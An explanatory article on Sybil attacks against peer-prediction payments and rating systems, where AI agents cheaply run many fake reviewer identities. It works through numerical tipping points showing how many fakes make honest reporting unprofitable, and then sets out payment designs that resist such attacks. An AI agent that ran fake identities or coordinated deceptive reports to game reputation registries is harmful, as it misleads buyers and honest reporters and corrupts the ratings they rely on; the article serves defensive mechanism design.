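# Sybil attacks on peer-based measurement by AI agents that create identities cheaply

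## How peer-based measurement works and what a Sybil attack is

Peer-based measurement scores reports, reporters or products by comparing or combining what several reporters say, without checking the truth directly. Examples include star ratings in online shops, peer review at journals, and the new public registries where AI agents leave feedback on one another. In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities that the system treats as separate participants. The value of each report depends on the other reports, so an actor who supplies enough of them can change which products the system rates as good or which answers it treats as honest.

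An operator who can check answers against the truth doesn't need peer-based measurement. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of getting honest answers that can't be verified, and advises against all of them where verification is possible. A weather forecaster whose pay depends on how well her forecast matches tomorrow's weather does best by stating her real belief, whatever the other forecasters say. Verification works even if there is only a small chance that an answer will be checked.

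Many questions never get an objective outcome to check ratings against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that gave peer prediction its name, lists several reasons. A product's quality may have no objective outcome, and its breakdown rate may be known only to its owners. An admissions committee member with a veto can make her own bad rating of a candidate come true. Other outcomes arrive too late to be used to reward raters. Hiring a second panel to judge the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to keep that panel honest. The remaining option is to compare raters with their peers.

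### What operators do with peer reports

Operators put peer reports to three uses, and one website may combine them. Paying the reporters is the use with the most mathematics behind it. Writing a review takes time and mostly benefits strangers, and reviewers have reasons to distort what they write, such as politeness or fear of retaliation. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that address both problems by rewarding a report according to how it relates to other people's reports on the same thing. A reporter's signal is what she privately observed, such as good or bad service. The reference report is someone else's report that the operator uses to score hers.

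An operator can rate a product, a seller or an AI agent without paying anyone, by averaging or counting the reports and publishing the result. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, distinguish two roles for such ratings: signalling, which informs buyers about a quality that stays fixed, and sanctioning, which makes cheating expensive for a seller who could treat each customer differently. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of AI agents, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes one of these registries as letting agents submit feedback on other agents and look up existing feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found Sybil attacks inflating the scores.

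Peer reports can also determine how much weight each reporter's assessments get. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, describes a circularity in which an author's reputation depends partly on the assessments she has made, and the weight of each assessment depends on her reputation. A fake account that collects praise therefore gets a good score and also makes its own praise count for more.

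Peer-based measurement depends on a reference distribution, which is the mix of reports that supplies the reference reports, averages or expected frequencies. An attacker can manipulate the results by changing this mix, without altering the payment formula or the averaging code.

### Why truth pays when the others are honest

The obvious way to reward honesty is to reward agreement. Von Ahn and Dabbish built a game that does this in 2004, in which two players label the same image and score when their labels match. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that her partner will is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than the more precise label.

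Miller and colleagues give a numerical example of the same problem. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. High-quality products satisfy 85% of raters and low-quality ones 45%, so before anyone reports, a rater has a 65% chance of being satisfied. A dissatisfied rater should still put the chance that the next rater is satisfied at 54%. If the site pays for agreement, she will report that she was satisfied too.

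Their remedy is to score the prediction that a report implies. The operator uses her report to calculate the probability of each possible reference report, then pays her according to how well those probabilities predicted the actual one. If she reports dissatisfaction, the operator puts the chance of a satisfied reference rater at 54%. If she reports satisfaction, the operator puts it at 71%. She believes the chance is 54%, so reporting her dissatisfaction truthfully gives her a higher expected score. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, she expects −0.69 for the truth and −0.75 for the lie.

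In a simple example from Jurca and Faltings, Alice hires a plumber. She believes that 80% of plumbers are good, that good ones satisfy 90% of their clients, and that bad ones satisfy 15%. Before the job, she therefore estimates her chance of good service at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%.

If the work turns out well, Alice thinks it 96% likely that her plumber is good, because good plumbers account for 0.72 of the 0.75 probability of good work. The chance that another client gets good service rises to 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 87%. If the work is bad, which had a 25% chance, good plumbers account for 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of that 0.25, so Alice thinks it 32% likely that her plumber is good. The other client's chance of good service then falls to 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.15 = 39%.

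A review site offers to pay Alice if her report matches one from another client of the same plumber, and nothing if it doesn't. A matching "good" earns $1.54 and a matching "bad" earns $2.62. If the other client is honest, Alice can expect the following:

| Alice's experience | Chance the other client says "good" | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 87% | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
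| Bad work | 39% | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

Telling the truth pays a dollar more than lying in both rows. The two odd-looking prices are the cheapest pair that guarantees that margin. If a plumber offered Alice fifty cents for a good review, it would be too little to make her better off lying, and the site's operators could scale up both prices if they were worried about larger bribes.

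Honesty here is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This requires Alice, the other clients and the site to share the same starting odds, and the plumber's quality to stay constant. Given that quality, each client's experience must be independent of the others'. The other client must also be honest, the condition a Sybil attacker targets.

### When everyone says "bad"

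Suppose every other client reports "bad" whatever happened. Alice is then guaranteed $2.62 if she also reports "bad" and gets nothing if she reports "good", so always reporting "bad" is a Nash equilibrium too. Always reporting "good" is another, and it pays $1.54 a report. Jurca and Faltings point out in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, an earlier paper built on the same example, that both pay more than honesty. Across good and bad jobs, an honest client earns an average of 0.75 × $1.34 + 0.25 × $1.60, or about $1.40. When everyone reports "bad", the site pays nearly twice that for each report and learns nothing about the plumbers.

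Lying can pay better than honesty because honest reports are noisy. The quality of any plumber's work varies, so two honest clients of the same plumber disagree about one time in five, and then neither earns anything. Liars who all give the same report never disagree. Jurca and Faltings proved more generally that with two possible reports and a single reference report, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a lying equilibrium that pays better.

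In 2014 Gao and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, play a simplified peer-prediction game over many rounds, and showed them what each outcome would earn. According to Lehmann, the players quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group on flat pay was more truthful. Coordination was easy because the players had many rounds to learn in and only four possible outcomes to consider. Telling the truth also took no effort, which makes flat pay look better than it would if honest reporting took work. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to assume that nobody will notice a lie that pays more.

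Designers have since made such lies less attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) leaves the other equilibria in place but sets the payments so that truth-telling pays more than any of them. This helps when separate people are choosing among equilibria, but one person who controls all the accounts can pick any combination of reports, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

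### The Sybil attack

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term, which Douceur credits to Brian Zill. It alludes to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was writing about peer-to-peer networks, many of which copy data to several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. The paper distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the label that others see. A network that chooses three identities to hold three copies may have chosen the same entity three times, leaving it with no backup. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

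Reports have the same weakness as copies of a file. Ten matching reviews from ten clients are good evidence, but they are worth very little if one person wrote them all. A principal is the person or organisation that controls one or more agents and identities. A fake reporter is an identity that a principal creates for a Sybil attack, whether a human, a script or an AI agent runs it.

Collusion is coordinated reporting by several participants, and a Sybil attack is the case in which one principal keeps all the proceeds. The difference matters because much of what limits ordinary collusion is the difficulty of dealing with other people. Jurca and Faltings describe several obstacles. Some reporters are honest on principle, and others cannot be reached by the organiser or fear disapproval. If the plan gives different people different lies to tell, the organiser has to know who they are, which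 leaves a trace. Tiny side-payments between strangers are awkward to arrange, and some rewards, such as the karma points that the news site Slashdot gives to useful contributors, cannot be transferred.

One of their payment rules, for four clients, pays a client only when exactly two of the other three agree with her, $6.29 for "good" and $12.37 for "bad". Unanimous lying therefore earns nothing. The four could still agree that three will say "bad" and one will say "good", which earns the three $12.37 each and the fourth next to nothing. An honest client can expect about $1.82, so an independent fourth client would want a share of the takings before agreeing. A principal who controls all four accounts has nobody to compensate and collects about $37, where four honest clients would expect $7.29 in total.

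That is the extreme case, in which the principal holds every account, and Jurca and Faltings think no payment rule can help. They also note that some rewards can't be usefully pooled across accounts. Ten Slashdot users with bad karma, for example, are not worth one with good karma, although money can be pooled without this problem.

A mechanism is Sybil-proof if no one can gain by adding identities. It is Sybil-resistant if adding identities may bring a gain, but one that is limited or costly to obtain. One such cost is stake, which is money that a participant locks up and that may determine how much weight their reports carry. Slashing means taking some or all of that stake as a penalty. Other defences use identity credentials. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, designed to conceal who that person is. An agent credential is a verifiable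 record that ties an AI agent to a principal and states what the agent may do.

### What AI agents change

Fake reporters existed before AI agents. Jurca and Faltings cite a 2004 report of authors writing fake Amazon reviews to boost their own books, and online shops have long faced outsourced teams that write fake product reviews. Whoever uses such a team has to recruit and pay its members and hope they keep quiet.

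An AI agent removes most of that trouble. It can open accounts and write a differently worded report for each, and its principal can copy it for the price of the computation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, illustrates the attack with an agent that holds four identities. Three of them report good dealings with the fourth, so another agent that looks up the fourth's record finds a well-reviewed business partner. Prost adds that identities cost essentially nothing where an identity is only a cryptographic key, and that generative models have made plausible text almost free. A well-written review was already weak evidence that a person had taken some trouble, and it is now weaker evidence of that.

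Checking accounts one by one may not reveal a Sybil attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a "Sybil swarm", a large set of agent identities that are each valid on their own but all controlled by one adversary. The number of agents can also be a very poor guide to the number of principals. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. That is nearly ninety agents per person on average. Running ninety agents is not in itself an attack, but a rating that gave each agent a vote would count the same people many times.

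Many people report honestly even when a lie would earn them more, and some of the payment rules that Jurca and Faltings designed rely on a share of reporters doing so. Long before today's agents existed, the two researchers expected that utility-maximising software might come to dominate online markets, and that it would misreport in cases where people often stay honest.

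## How fake reporters move the standard of comparison

An attacker can make honest reporting unprofitable for everyone else without taking over the whole system. In the plumber example, a few fake clients are enough.

### The plumber example under attack

Suppose a rival of Alice's plumber opens several accounts on the review site, poses as a different client on each, and reports "bad" every time. The site draws Alice's reference report at random from everyone else's reports, and q is the share of those reports that come from fakes. The site still pays $1.54 for a matching "good" and $2.62 for a matching "bad". Alice has a rough idea of how many fakes there are. The tipping points below are new calculations from the probabilities and prices that Jurca and Faltings chose, not results from their paper.

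Alice's choice depends only on p, the chance that her reference report is "good". Reporting "good" earns her 1.54 × p on average, and reporting "bad" earns her 2.62 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p = 2.62 / (1.54 + 2.62) = 0.63, so she earns more by reporting "good" when p is above 63% and "bad" when it is below. When everyone else is honest, she puts p at 87% after seeing good work and 39% after seeing bad work, so she earns more by telling the truth in both cases.

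Fake reporters that always report "bad" lower p. If a fraction q of the possible reference reports are fake, p after good work falls to 0.87 × (1 − q), which reaches 0.63 when q = 1 − 0.63/0.87, or about 28%. Above that share, a satisfied client earns more by claiming that the work was bad.

If the plumber himself runs the fakes, they will all report "good". After bad work, p rises to 0.39 × (1 − q) + q, or 0.39 + 0.61q. It reaches 0.63 when q is about 39%, and above that a dissatisfied client earns more by reporting "good".

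With ten honest clients in all, Alice has nine honest reports to be matched with, plus the fakes. Four fakes reporting "bad" or six reporting "good" are enough:

| Fakes | Share of Alice's possible references | Alice's experience | Chance the reference is "good" | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reporting "bad" | 3/12 = 25% | Good work | 65% | $1.00 | $0.91 |
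| 4 reporting "bad" | 4/13 = 31% | Good work | 60% | $0.93 | $1.04 |
| 5 reporting "good" | 5/14 = 36% | Bad work | 61% | $0.94 | $1.03 |
| 6 reporting "good" | 6/15 = 40% | Bad work | 63% | $0.98 | $0.96 |

Smaller numbers of fakes also do damage by reducing honesty's usual one-dollar advantage over lying. With three fakes reporting "good", a dissatisfied Alice gains only 36 cents by telling the truth, so the fifty-cent bribe that failed before now works.

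If the site doubles both prices, the margin for honesty doubles, but the tipping points don't move, because the cutoff of 63% depends only on the ratio between the prices. Changing the ratio helps against one kind of fake and hurts against the other. The best compromise is a cutoff of about 59%, at which both tipping points are 32%. In general, if a and b are the chances of a good reference report after good and bad work, the highest tipping point that any pair of prices can achieve against both kinds of fake is (a − b) / (1 + a − b), here 0.48/1.48. The less one client's experience reveals about another's, the fewer fakes it takes to reach that point. Rules that use several reference reports, including those that Jurca and Faltings designed against Sybil attacks, can tolerate a larger share of fakes.

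Real clients also vary in how satisfied they are. Someone whose plumber did a tolerable job might put the chance that a reference report will be "good" at 70%, and she would switch to "bad" once fakes made up only 10% of the references. Her switch adds another "bad" report to the pool, which gives slightly happier clients a reason to follow. Even without an attacker, peer prediction is fragile when people have finely graded experiences but only two reports to choose from. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that, for several well-known payment rules, most of the equilibria that exist with two possible experiences disappear in this setting.

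### Forecasts as a target

The plumber payments require the site to know the probabilities involved. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking each person for an answer and a forecast of how many others will give each answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than the crowd forecast. This favours honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others share their experience. A client who got bad work forecasts more bad work than the other clients do, so she thinks the crowd's forecast of "bad" is too low.

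The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who gave it and the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A separate score rewards accurate forecasts. A fake reporter can raise the ratio both by giving an answer, which increases its share, and by predicting that hardly anyone will give it, which lowers the geometric mean.

Take a good plumber with 100 reviewers. Satisfied clients forecast that 13% of reports will be "bad", and dissatisfied ones forecast 61%, as in the original example. If ten of the reviewers are fakes who report "bad" and forecast 1%, the scores change as follows:

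| Reviewers | Share reporting "bad" | Geometric mean forecast of "bad" | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest | 10% | 15.2% | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| 90 honest, 10 fake | 19% | 11.6% | +0.50 | −0.01 |

"Bad" is now surprisingly common, and a satisfied client would do better to report it. Five fakes would already put it slightly ahead.

If the two scores have equal weight, an absurd forecast of 1% lowers each fake's total by about 0.40, but its answer adds 0.50. Each fake still gains 0.10 overall, while a satisfied honest client ends up slightly below zero. With these weights everybody's scores add up to zero, so the fakes' gains come out of the satisfied clients' scores.

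Smaller forecasts do more harm, because a single forecast near zero can bring a geometric mean as close to zero as the attacker likes. If the operator accepted a forecast of one in a hundred billion billion, one fake among the 100 reviewers could make "bad" the better-paid answer. An operator who uses this formula therefore needs to set a minimum forecast.

Large crowds dilute a fixed number of fakes, and Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that Prelec's guarantee needs the number of participants to go to infinity, or at least be very large. But a large crowd gives little protection if the attacker can add fakes as the crowd grows. Their alternative pays individuals for agreeing with each other but cuts everyone's pay when there is too much agreement overall. Truth-telling then pays more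 than any other strategy that everybody shares, except for relabelling, such as everyone swapping "good" and "bad". They consider relabelling unnatural because it takes extreme coordination, but one principal with many accounts can coordinate them easily.

### Rewards that depend on past reports

The peer truth serum is simpler for participants, who only give an answer. It pays for agreement, and pays more when the answer is rare. A match on an answer earns C/R, where C is a constant and R is the published share of past reports that gave that answer. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) proved in *Peer Truth Serum* that this is essentially the only rule of its kind with the properties they wanted, including no expected profit for someone who just repeats the published frequencies.

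Suppose that 75% of past reports about plumbers are "good" and C is one dollar. A matching "good" earns $1.33 and a matching "bad" earns $4. After good work, Alice expects 0.87 × $1.33 = $1.16 for the truth and 0.13 × $4 = $0.52 for a lie. After bad work, she expects $2.44 for the truth and $0.52 for a lie.

The high price on rare answers makes the rule easier to attack with fake "bad" reports. Her cutoff is now 75%, so these fakes need to make up only 14% of the reference reports to make a satisfied client lie. Two fakes added to nine honest references would be enough, compared with four under the original prices. Fakes reporting "good" would need to make up 59%.

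An attacker can also corrupt the history that sets R without changing the current reports. Suppose the published record has 100 reports, 25 of them "bad". If 93 fakes add "good" reports, the share of "bad" falls below 13%, and the payment for a matching "bad" report rises so much that even a satisfied client expects to earn more by reporting "bad".

Faltings and colleagues call this kind of lie helpful because it pulls the published share back towards the truth. They prove that the record still converges on the true frequencies, assuming that reporters don't collude and that they share a starting belief better informed than the record. They also found that, even without fake reporters, helpful lying often ends with everyone giving the same under-reported answer regardless of what they saw. At that point, a reporter who gives a different answer matches nobody and earns nothing.

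A steady attack loses some of its effect once the record includes the fake reports. Suppose fakes have made up 30% of reports for a long time, always reporting "bad", and the honest clients have stayed honest. Then 52.5% of the reports on record are now "good". A satisfied client expects a "good" reference 61% of the time, so she earns 0.61/0.525 = $1.16 for the truth and 0.39/0.475 = $0.82 for the lie. Honesty pays more than lying again, but the published figure still makes plumbers look much worse than they are.

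If the fakes all switch to "good" on the same day, the record still reflects their earlier reports. A dissatisfied client then has a 57% chance of a "good" reference, so she can expect to earn $1.09 by reporting "good" and only $0.90 by telling the truth. The same 30% of fakes could not have made her lie if the record had never been tampered with. An attacker who keeps switching can therefore do more damage than one who keeps telling the same lie.

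Simulations based on real air-pollution measurements gave more encouraging results than the plumber example. Faltings and colleagues found that an attacker needed a majority of the sensors to game an adapted version of the rule. Pollution readings have many possible values and a detailed map to compare them with, whereas the plumber site has one rare answer that earns a very high reward.

### Agreement across many tasks

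In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make it worthless for everyone to keep giving the same answer, provided that each person answers several similar questions. Two reporters earn a point if they agree on a task they share, and lose a point if one's answer to a second task matches the other's answer to a third. Their expected score is

P(agree on the same task) − P(agree on different tasks).

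Two reporters' score is the rate at which they agree on the same task minus the rate at which they agree on different tasks. If both always answer "yes", both rates are 1 and they score 1 − 1 = 0. Reporters who look at the tasks agree more often on the same task than on different ones, so they score above 0.

If "yes" and "no" are equally often the right answer to a task, and reporters are right 80% of the time, two reporters give the same answer to the same task with probability 0.68 (0.64 that both are right plus 0.04 that both are wrong). Their answers to different tasks match half the time. Their score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

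Suppose a principal's accounts all use the same arbitrary rule to answer each task, such as answering "yes" if the question contains an even number of letters. They agree on every shared task and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. They earn almost three times as much as honest reporters without learning anything about the tasks.

| Who is compared | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Score |
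|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest reporters | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Two accounts that always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two fakes with a shared arbitrary answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A fake and an honest reporter | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This doesn't contradict the theorems about these rules. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a reporter's answer to a task depends only on what she observed there, and that reporters see the tasks in random order so that they can't plan their answers one by one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes the same assumption as common in the field. Shuffling stops people from agreeing that task seven will be a "yes", but it doesn't stop software from reading the question and applying the same rule wherever the task appears.

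Shnayder and colleagues credit Gao and others with pointing out that reporters may do better by coordinating on some unintended source of information, and with suggesting random checks against the truth. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gives the example of colluders who answer with the first letter of the question without reading the rest. Copies of one AI model might also agree without anyone planning it, because they make the same mistakes.

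How much the fakes earn depends on how often the operator compares them with each other. With ten honest reporters and five fakes, 4 of a fake's 14 comparisons are with other fakes, and it earns an average of 0.14 a task. An honest reporter is compared with other honest reporters in 9 of 14 comparisons and earns an average of 0.12. With only four fakes, honest reporters earn slightly more than fakes.

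The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule has trouble with questions that have more than two possible answers, because one answer can make a similar answer more likely. If one grader gives an essay two out of five, for example, another grader is more likely to have given it a three. Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 grading questions from online courses and found that the condition the rule needs held for only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none with more.

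Their solution, correlated agreement, treats two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For each pair of answers i and j, it uses the sign of

P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j).

On the balanced yes/no tasks, this is the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, so the fakes again score 0.50. On a five-point scale where only equal and neighbouring marks count as matches, they can score higher by all giving an essay the same mark, chosen at random from one, three and five. Their marks then always match on the same essay but only a third of the time on different essays, which gives them a score of 0.67.

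One version of correlated agreement, meant for operators who don't know which answers are correlated, estimates the correlations from the reports. Fake reporters can then influence which answers count as matching, as well as submit matching answers. New designs still build on correlated agreement. For example, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to groups of devices that train a model together.

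Under these rules, fake reporters reduce an honest reporter's reward but don't give her a reason to lie, as long as she can't guess the answers the fakes share. Comparisons with the fakes then add nothing to her reward on average, whatever she reports, while comparisons with other honest reporters still reward the truth.

To give honest reporters negative scores against the fakes, an attacker has to study the tasks and deliberately give wrong answers. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) calculates how many such adversaries correlated agreement can tolerate. If the honest crowd is as accurate as anyone can be, the mechanism still rewards truth-telling as long as fewer than half of the reporters are adversaries. The limit is lower if the attacker knows more than the crowd. For example, the theorem gives a limit of 37.5% when honest reporters are right 80% of the time and the attacker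 always knows the right answer and reports the opposite. A direct calculation gives the same limit. An honest reporter scores 0.18 against her honest peers and 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 against the fakes, so her average score is zero when 37.5% of her peers are fake.

If the fakes' even-letters rule becomes known, anyone can use it. A reporter who adopts the rule earns 0.50 whenever she is compared with a fake, while an honest reporter earns 0.18 whenever she is compared with another honest one. She earns more by using the rule once fakes supply more than 26% of her comparisons. A theorem that covers attacks by nearly half the crowd therefore doesn't rule out a smaller attack that gives honest reporters a reason to join.

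Kong's own rule has a stronger guarantee. Truth-telling is a best choice whatever strategies the other reporters use, as long as each applies its strategy consistently across tasks. For yes/no questions, the rule needs only four tasks. It puts the frequencies of each pair of answers into a square table and bases payment on the square of the table's determinant, which is zero when the two reporters' answers are unrelated. For two honest reporters in the example above, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. For two fakes that give the same arbitrary answer on each task, it is 0.5² = 0.25. After squaring, the fakes earn nearly eight times as much as the honest reporters, a wider gap than under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule.

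### Averages and medians

Where a site publishes ratings without paying for them, the attacker only needs to move the published figure. If n honest ratings have an average of μ and an attacker adds m ratings of f, the average moves by

m / (n + m) × (f − μ).

If a product has 20 honest ratings averaging three stars, five fake five-star ratings raise the average to 3.4, and ten raise it to 3.67. Each additional fake rating adds less, so raising the average to 4.5 would take 60. But sellers often need only to overtake a competitor. Fifteen fake five-star ratings would move a product with 100 ratings averaging 4.2 past a rival at 4.3.

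Operators often use the median, the middle rating, to limit the influence of extreme reports. This makes a large difference on an open-ended scale. If 20 sensors report a temperature of 50 degrees and one fake reports 10,000, the average rises to 524 but the median stays at 50. A five-star scale already limits each fake to five stars, and the benefit of using the median there depends on how much the honest raters agree.

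Suppose that one product has four honest ratings at each level from one star to five. Another has sixteen threes, two twos and two fours. Both have an average and a median of three. Five-star fakes change them as follows:

| Fakes added to 20 honest ratings | Average, either product | Median, mixed opinions | Median, close agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 4 | 3 |
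| 15 | 3.86 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 4.11 | 5 | 5 |

When opinions are mixed, five fake raters move the median by a whole star and the average by less than half a star. As long as honest raters outnumber the fakes, the median must lie within the range of honest ratings, but this is no constraint if those ratings cover the whole scale. Once the fakes outnumber the honest raters, they can set the median to any rating they choose.

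### Income, scores and lost honesty

These attacks do three kinds of harm. The attacker may collect money, the published score becomes less accurate, and honest reporters may lose their reason to stay honest. Operators have to address each harm separately, because preventing one may not prevent the others. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, similarly distinguishes giving people reasons to report accurately from limiting the effect of bad reports on the final estimate.

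On the plumber site, four fakes reporting "bad" at first earn an average of $1.11 each, because each matches another fake or a dissatisfied client about 42% of the time. An honest client earned $1.40 before the attack. The rival may not care, because the share of "good" reports has dropped from 75% to 54%, and damaging the plumber's reputation can be worth far more to him than the site's payments. If satisfied clients then start lying, every report is "bad" and each fake collects the full $2.62.

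In the multi-task attack, by contrast, the fakes earn a lot, but their arbitrary answers are right half the time, so they add noise to the results without favouring either side. Honest reporters still earn more by telling the truth than by guessing. On a site that pays nobody, the score can be completely wrong even though the fakes earn nothing directly and there is no payment to give honest people a reason to lie.

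An operator who identifies the fakes can stop paying them and recalculate the score without their reports, but restoring honesty among the real reporters is harder. Suppose the plumber site deletes all four fakes after its ten real clients have learned to report "bad" every time. The clients are still stuck in the equilibrium where everyone reports "bad", because none of them gains by being the only one to tell the truth.

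The threshold is the same as before, but the "bad" reports now come from real people. Alice does better by telling the truth only if fewer than 28% of her nine possible references, or at most two, always report "bad". At least seven of the other clients would therefore have to become honest again before she would benefit from joining them. The site can't solve this by deleting accounts, because the liars are its real clients and their false reports stay in the record.

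How easily honesty recovers depends on the payment rule. Shnayder and colleagues describe a separate study that modelled reporters gradually switching to strategies that earned more. Truth-telling was much more stable when it earned more than the alternatives. The plumber payments make it earn less. Under the multi-task rules, always giving the same answer earns nothing, so reporters have less reason to keep lying.

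Even under those rules, reporters who have stopped making an effort may not start again once the fakes are removed. Suppose a reporter examines a task properly only if she expects to earn more than 0.10 points for it. Among honest peers she earns 0.18, so she does the work. If fakes with arbitrary answers make up more than 44% of her comparisons, her expected score falls below 0.10, and she has no reason to do more than guess. Once her nine colleagues are guessing too, removing the fakes isn't enough, because at least six of them would have to start working again before her own effort was worthwhile. Kong notes that no rule of this type can reward effort when nobody else is making any.

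Clients may have a reason to lie even if no attack happens. Alice can't count the fakes on the site, so she acts on her estimate. If she believes that a third of the reviews are fake complaints, lying about good work looks profitable to her whether or not she is right. A site that has removed every fake account still has to convince its clients that it has done so, and that the other clients believe it too.

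## Designing payments so that a Sybil attacker reports the truth

An operator who can't stop people from opening extra accounts can try to design payments so that an attacker earns most when its reports match what its identities really experienced. The site then gets accurate reports, and it matters much less how many come from one principal.

This approach lets newcomers report at once without revealing who they are, because the operator needs no passports, deposits or list of trusted members. It also keeps information that a ban on multiple accounts would throw away. For example, if a company's forty agents have each used a web service, the company has forty real experiences that other customers would like to know about. Jurca and Faltings suggest web services as an application because clients only have to report whether the provider delivered the promised level of service. In theory, the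 payments can also deter an attacker who holds nearly all the accounts, a situation in which an average or median of the reports would be useless.

### Paying for the attacker's total

The plumber site in the earlier examples compared Alice's report with one other. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with all the others and base the payment on how many of those are "good". The designer then has a whole table of payments to choose, and finds the cheapest one that satisfies a list of linear inequalities by using linear programming, a standard method for such problems.

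Suppose the site collects N reports and the attacker controls k of them. Of its k identities, c had good experiences, and it submits r "good" reports. Its expected income is

V(r|c) = Σₙ Pr[n|c] × [ r × τ(good, r − 1 + n) + (k − r) × τ(bad, r + n) ]

Here n is the number of "good" reports from the N − k honest clients, and the sum runs over every value of n from 0 to N − k. Pr[n|c] is the probability the attacker gives to each value after pooling what its own identities saw. τ is the payment table. Each of the attacker's r "good" reports earns τ(good, r − 1 + n), because the other "good" reports are the attacker's remaining r − 1 and the n from honest clients. Each of its k − r "bad" reports earns τ(bad, r + n), because all r + n "good" reports are among the others.

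The linear program requires V(c|c) to exceed V(r|c) by a set margin for every true total c and every false total r. Among the payment tables that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the lowest average payment for an honest report.

For the plumber example, with six reports, an attacker who holds three of them and a margin of one dollar, Jurca and Faltings get this table:

| "Good" reports among the other five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
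|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for "bad" | $20.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4.40 | $9.98 |
| Payment for "good" | $45.54 | $28.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4.31 |

An attacker who controls three accounts can earn less by lying, even though some of these payments look perverse. A client who reports "good" when everyone else reports "bad" gets $45.54, more than twice the $20.85 she would get for agreeing. Suppose all three of the attacker's accounts got bad work. The plumber is then almost certainly bad, and there is a 61% chance that the three honest clients will all report "bad". If they do, three truthful reports earn the attacker 3 × $20.85 = $62.55. Switching one report to "good" would earn $45.54 for that account, but the other two would earn nothing because the "bad" reports would no longer be unanimous.

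The attacker's expected income in every case, worked out from the table, is:

| Attacker's good experiences | Reports 0 "good" | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **$38.2** | $37.2 | $35.5 | $0.1 |
| 1 | $28.9 | **$29.8** | $28.8 | $2.4 |
| 2 | $2.2 | $8.9 | **$9.9** | $8.9 |
| 3 | $0.1 | $7.3 | $8.4 | **$9.4** |

The truthful total is the best choice in each row, by about a dollar over the nearest lie. With this protection, an honest report costs the site $4.95 on average, whereas the cheapest payments for six reports would cost $1.15 if there were no attacker.

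### One honest report is enough, at a price

Jurca and Faltings proved that payments can make truthful reporting the attacker's best strategy even if the attacker controls every report but one. Their construction uses the number of good experiences the attacker reports to forecast the remaining report. For example, if five accounts report three good experiences and two bad ones, the forecast is that the sixth client will report "good" with a probability of 84%. The site pays the five accounts a combined amount that depends on how accurate the forecast was, using the same kind of scoring rule as ordinary peer prediction. Each possible number of good reports implies a different forecast, so the attacker does best by reporting the true number. The site doesn't need to know which of the six reports is the honest one.

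Some of these forecasts are nearly identical, so rewarding the truth requires large differences in payment. The chance that the sixth client says "good" is 89.88% if four of the attacker's five plumbing jobs went well and 90.00% if all five did. For the truth to pay a dollar more on average than the lie in both cases, the amount by which the sixth client's report changes the attacker's payment has to differ by at least $1,660 between reporting four good jobs and reporting five.

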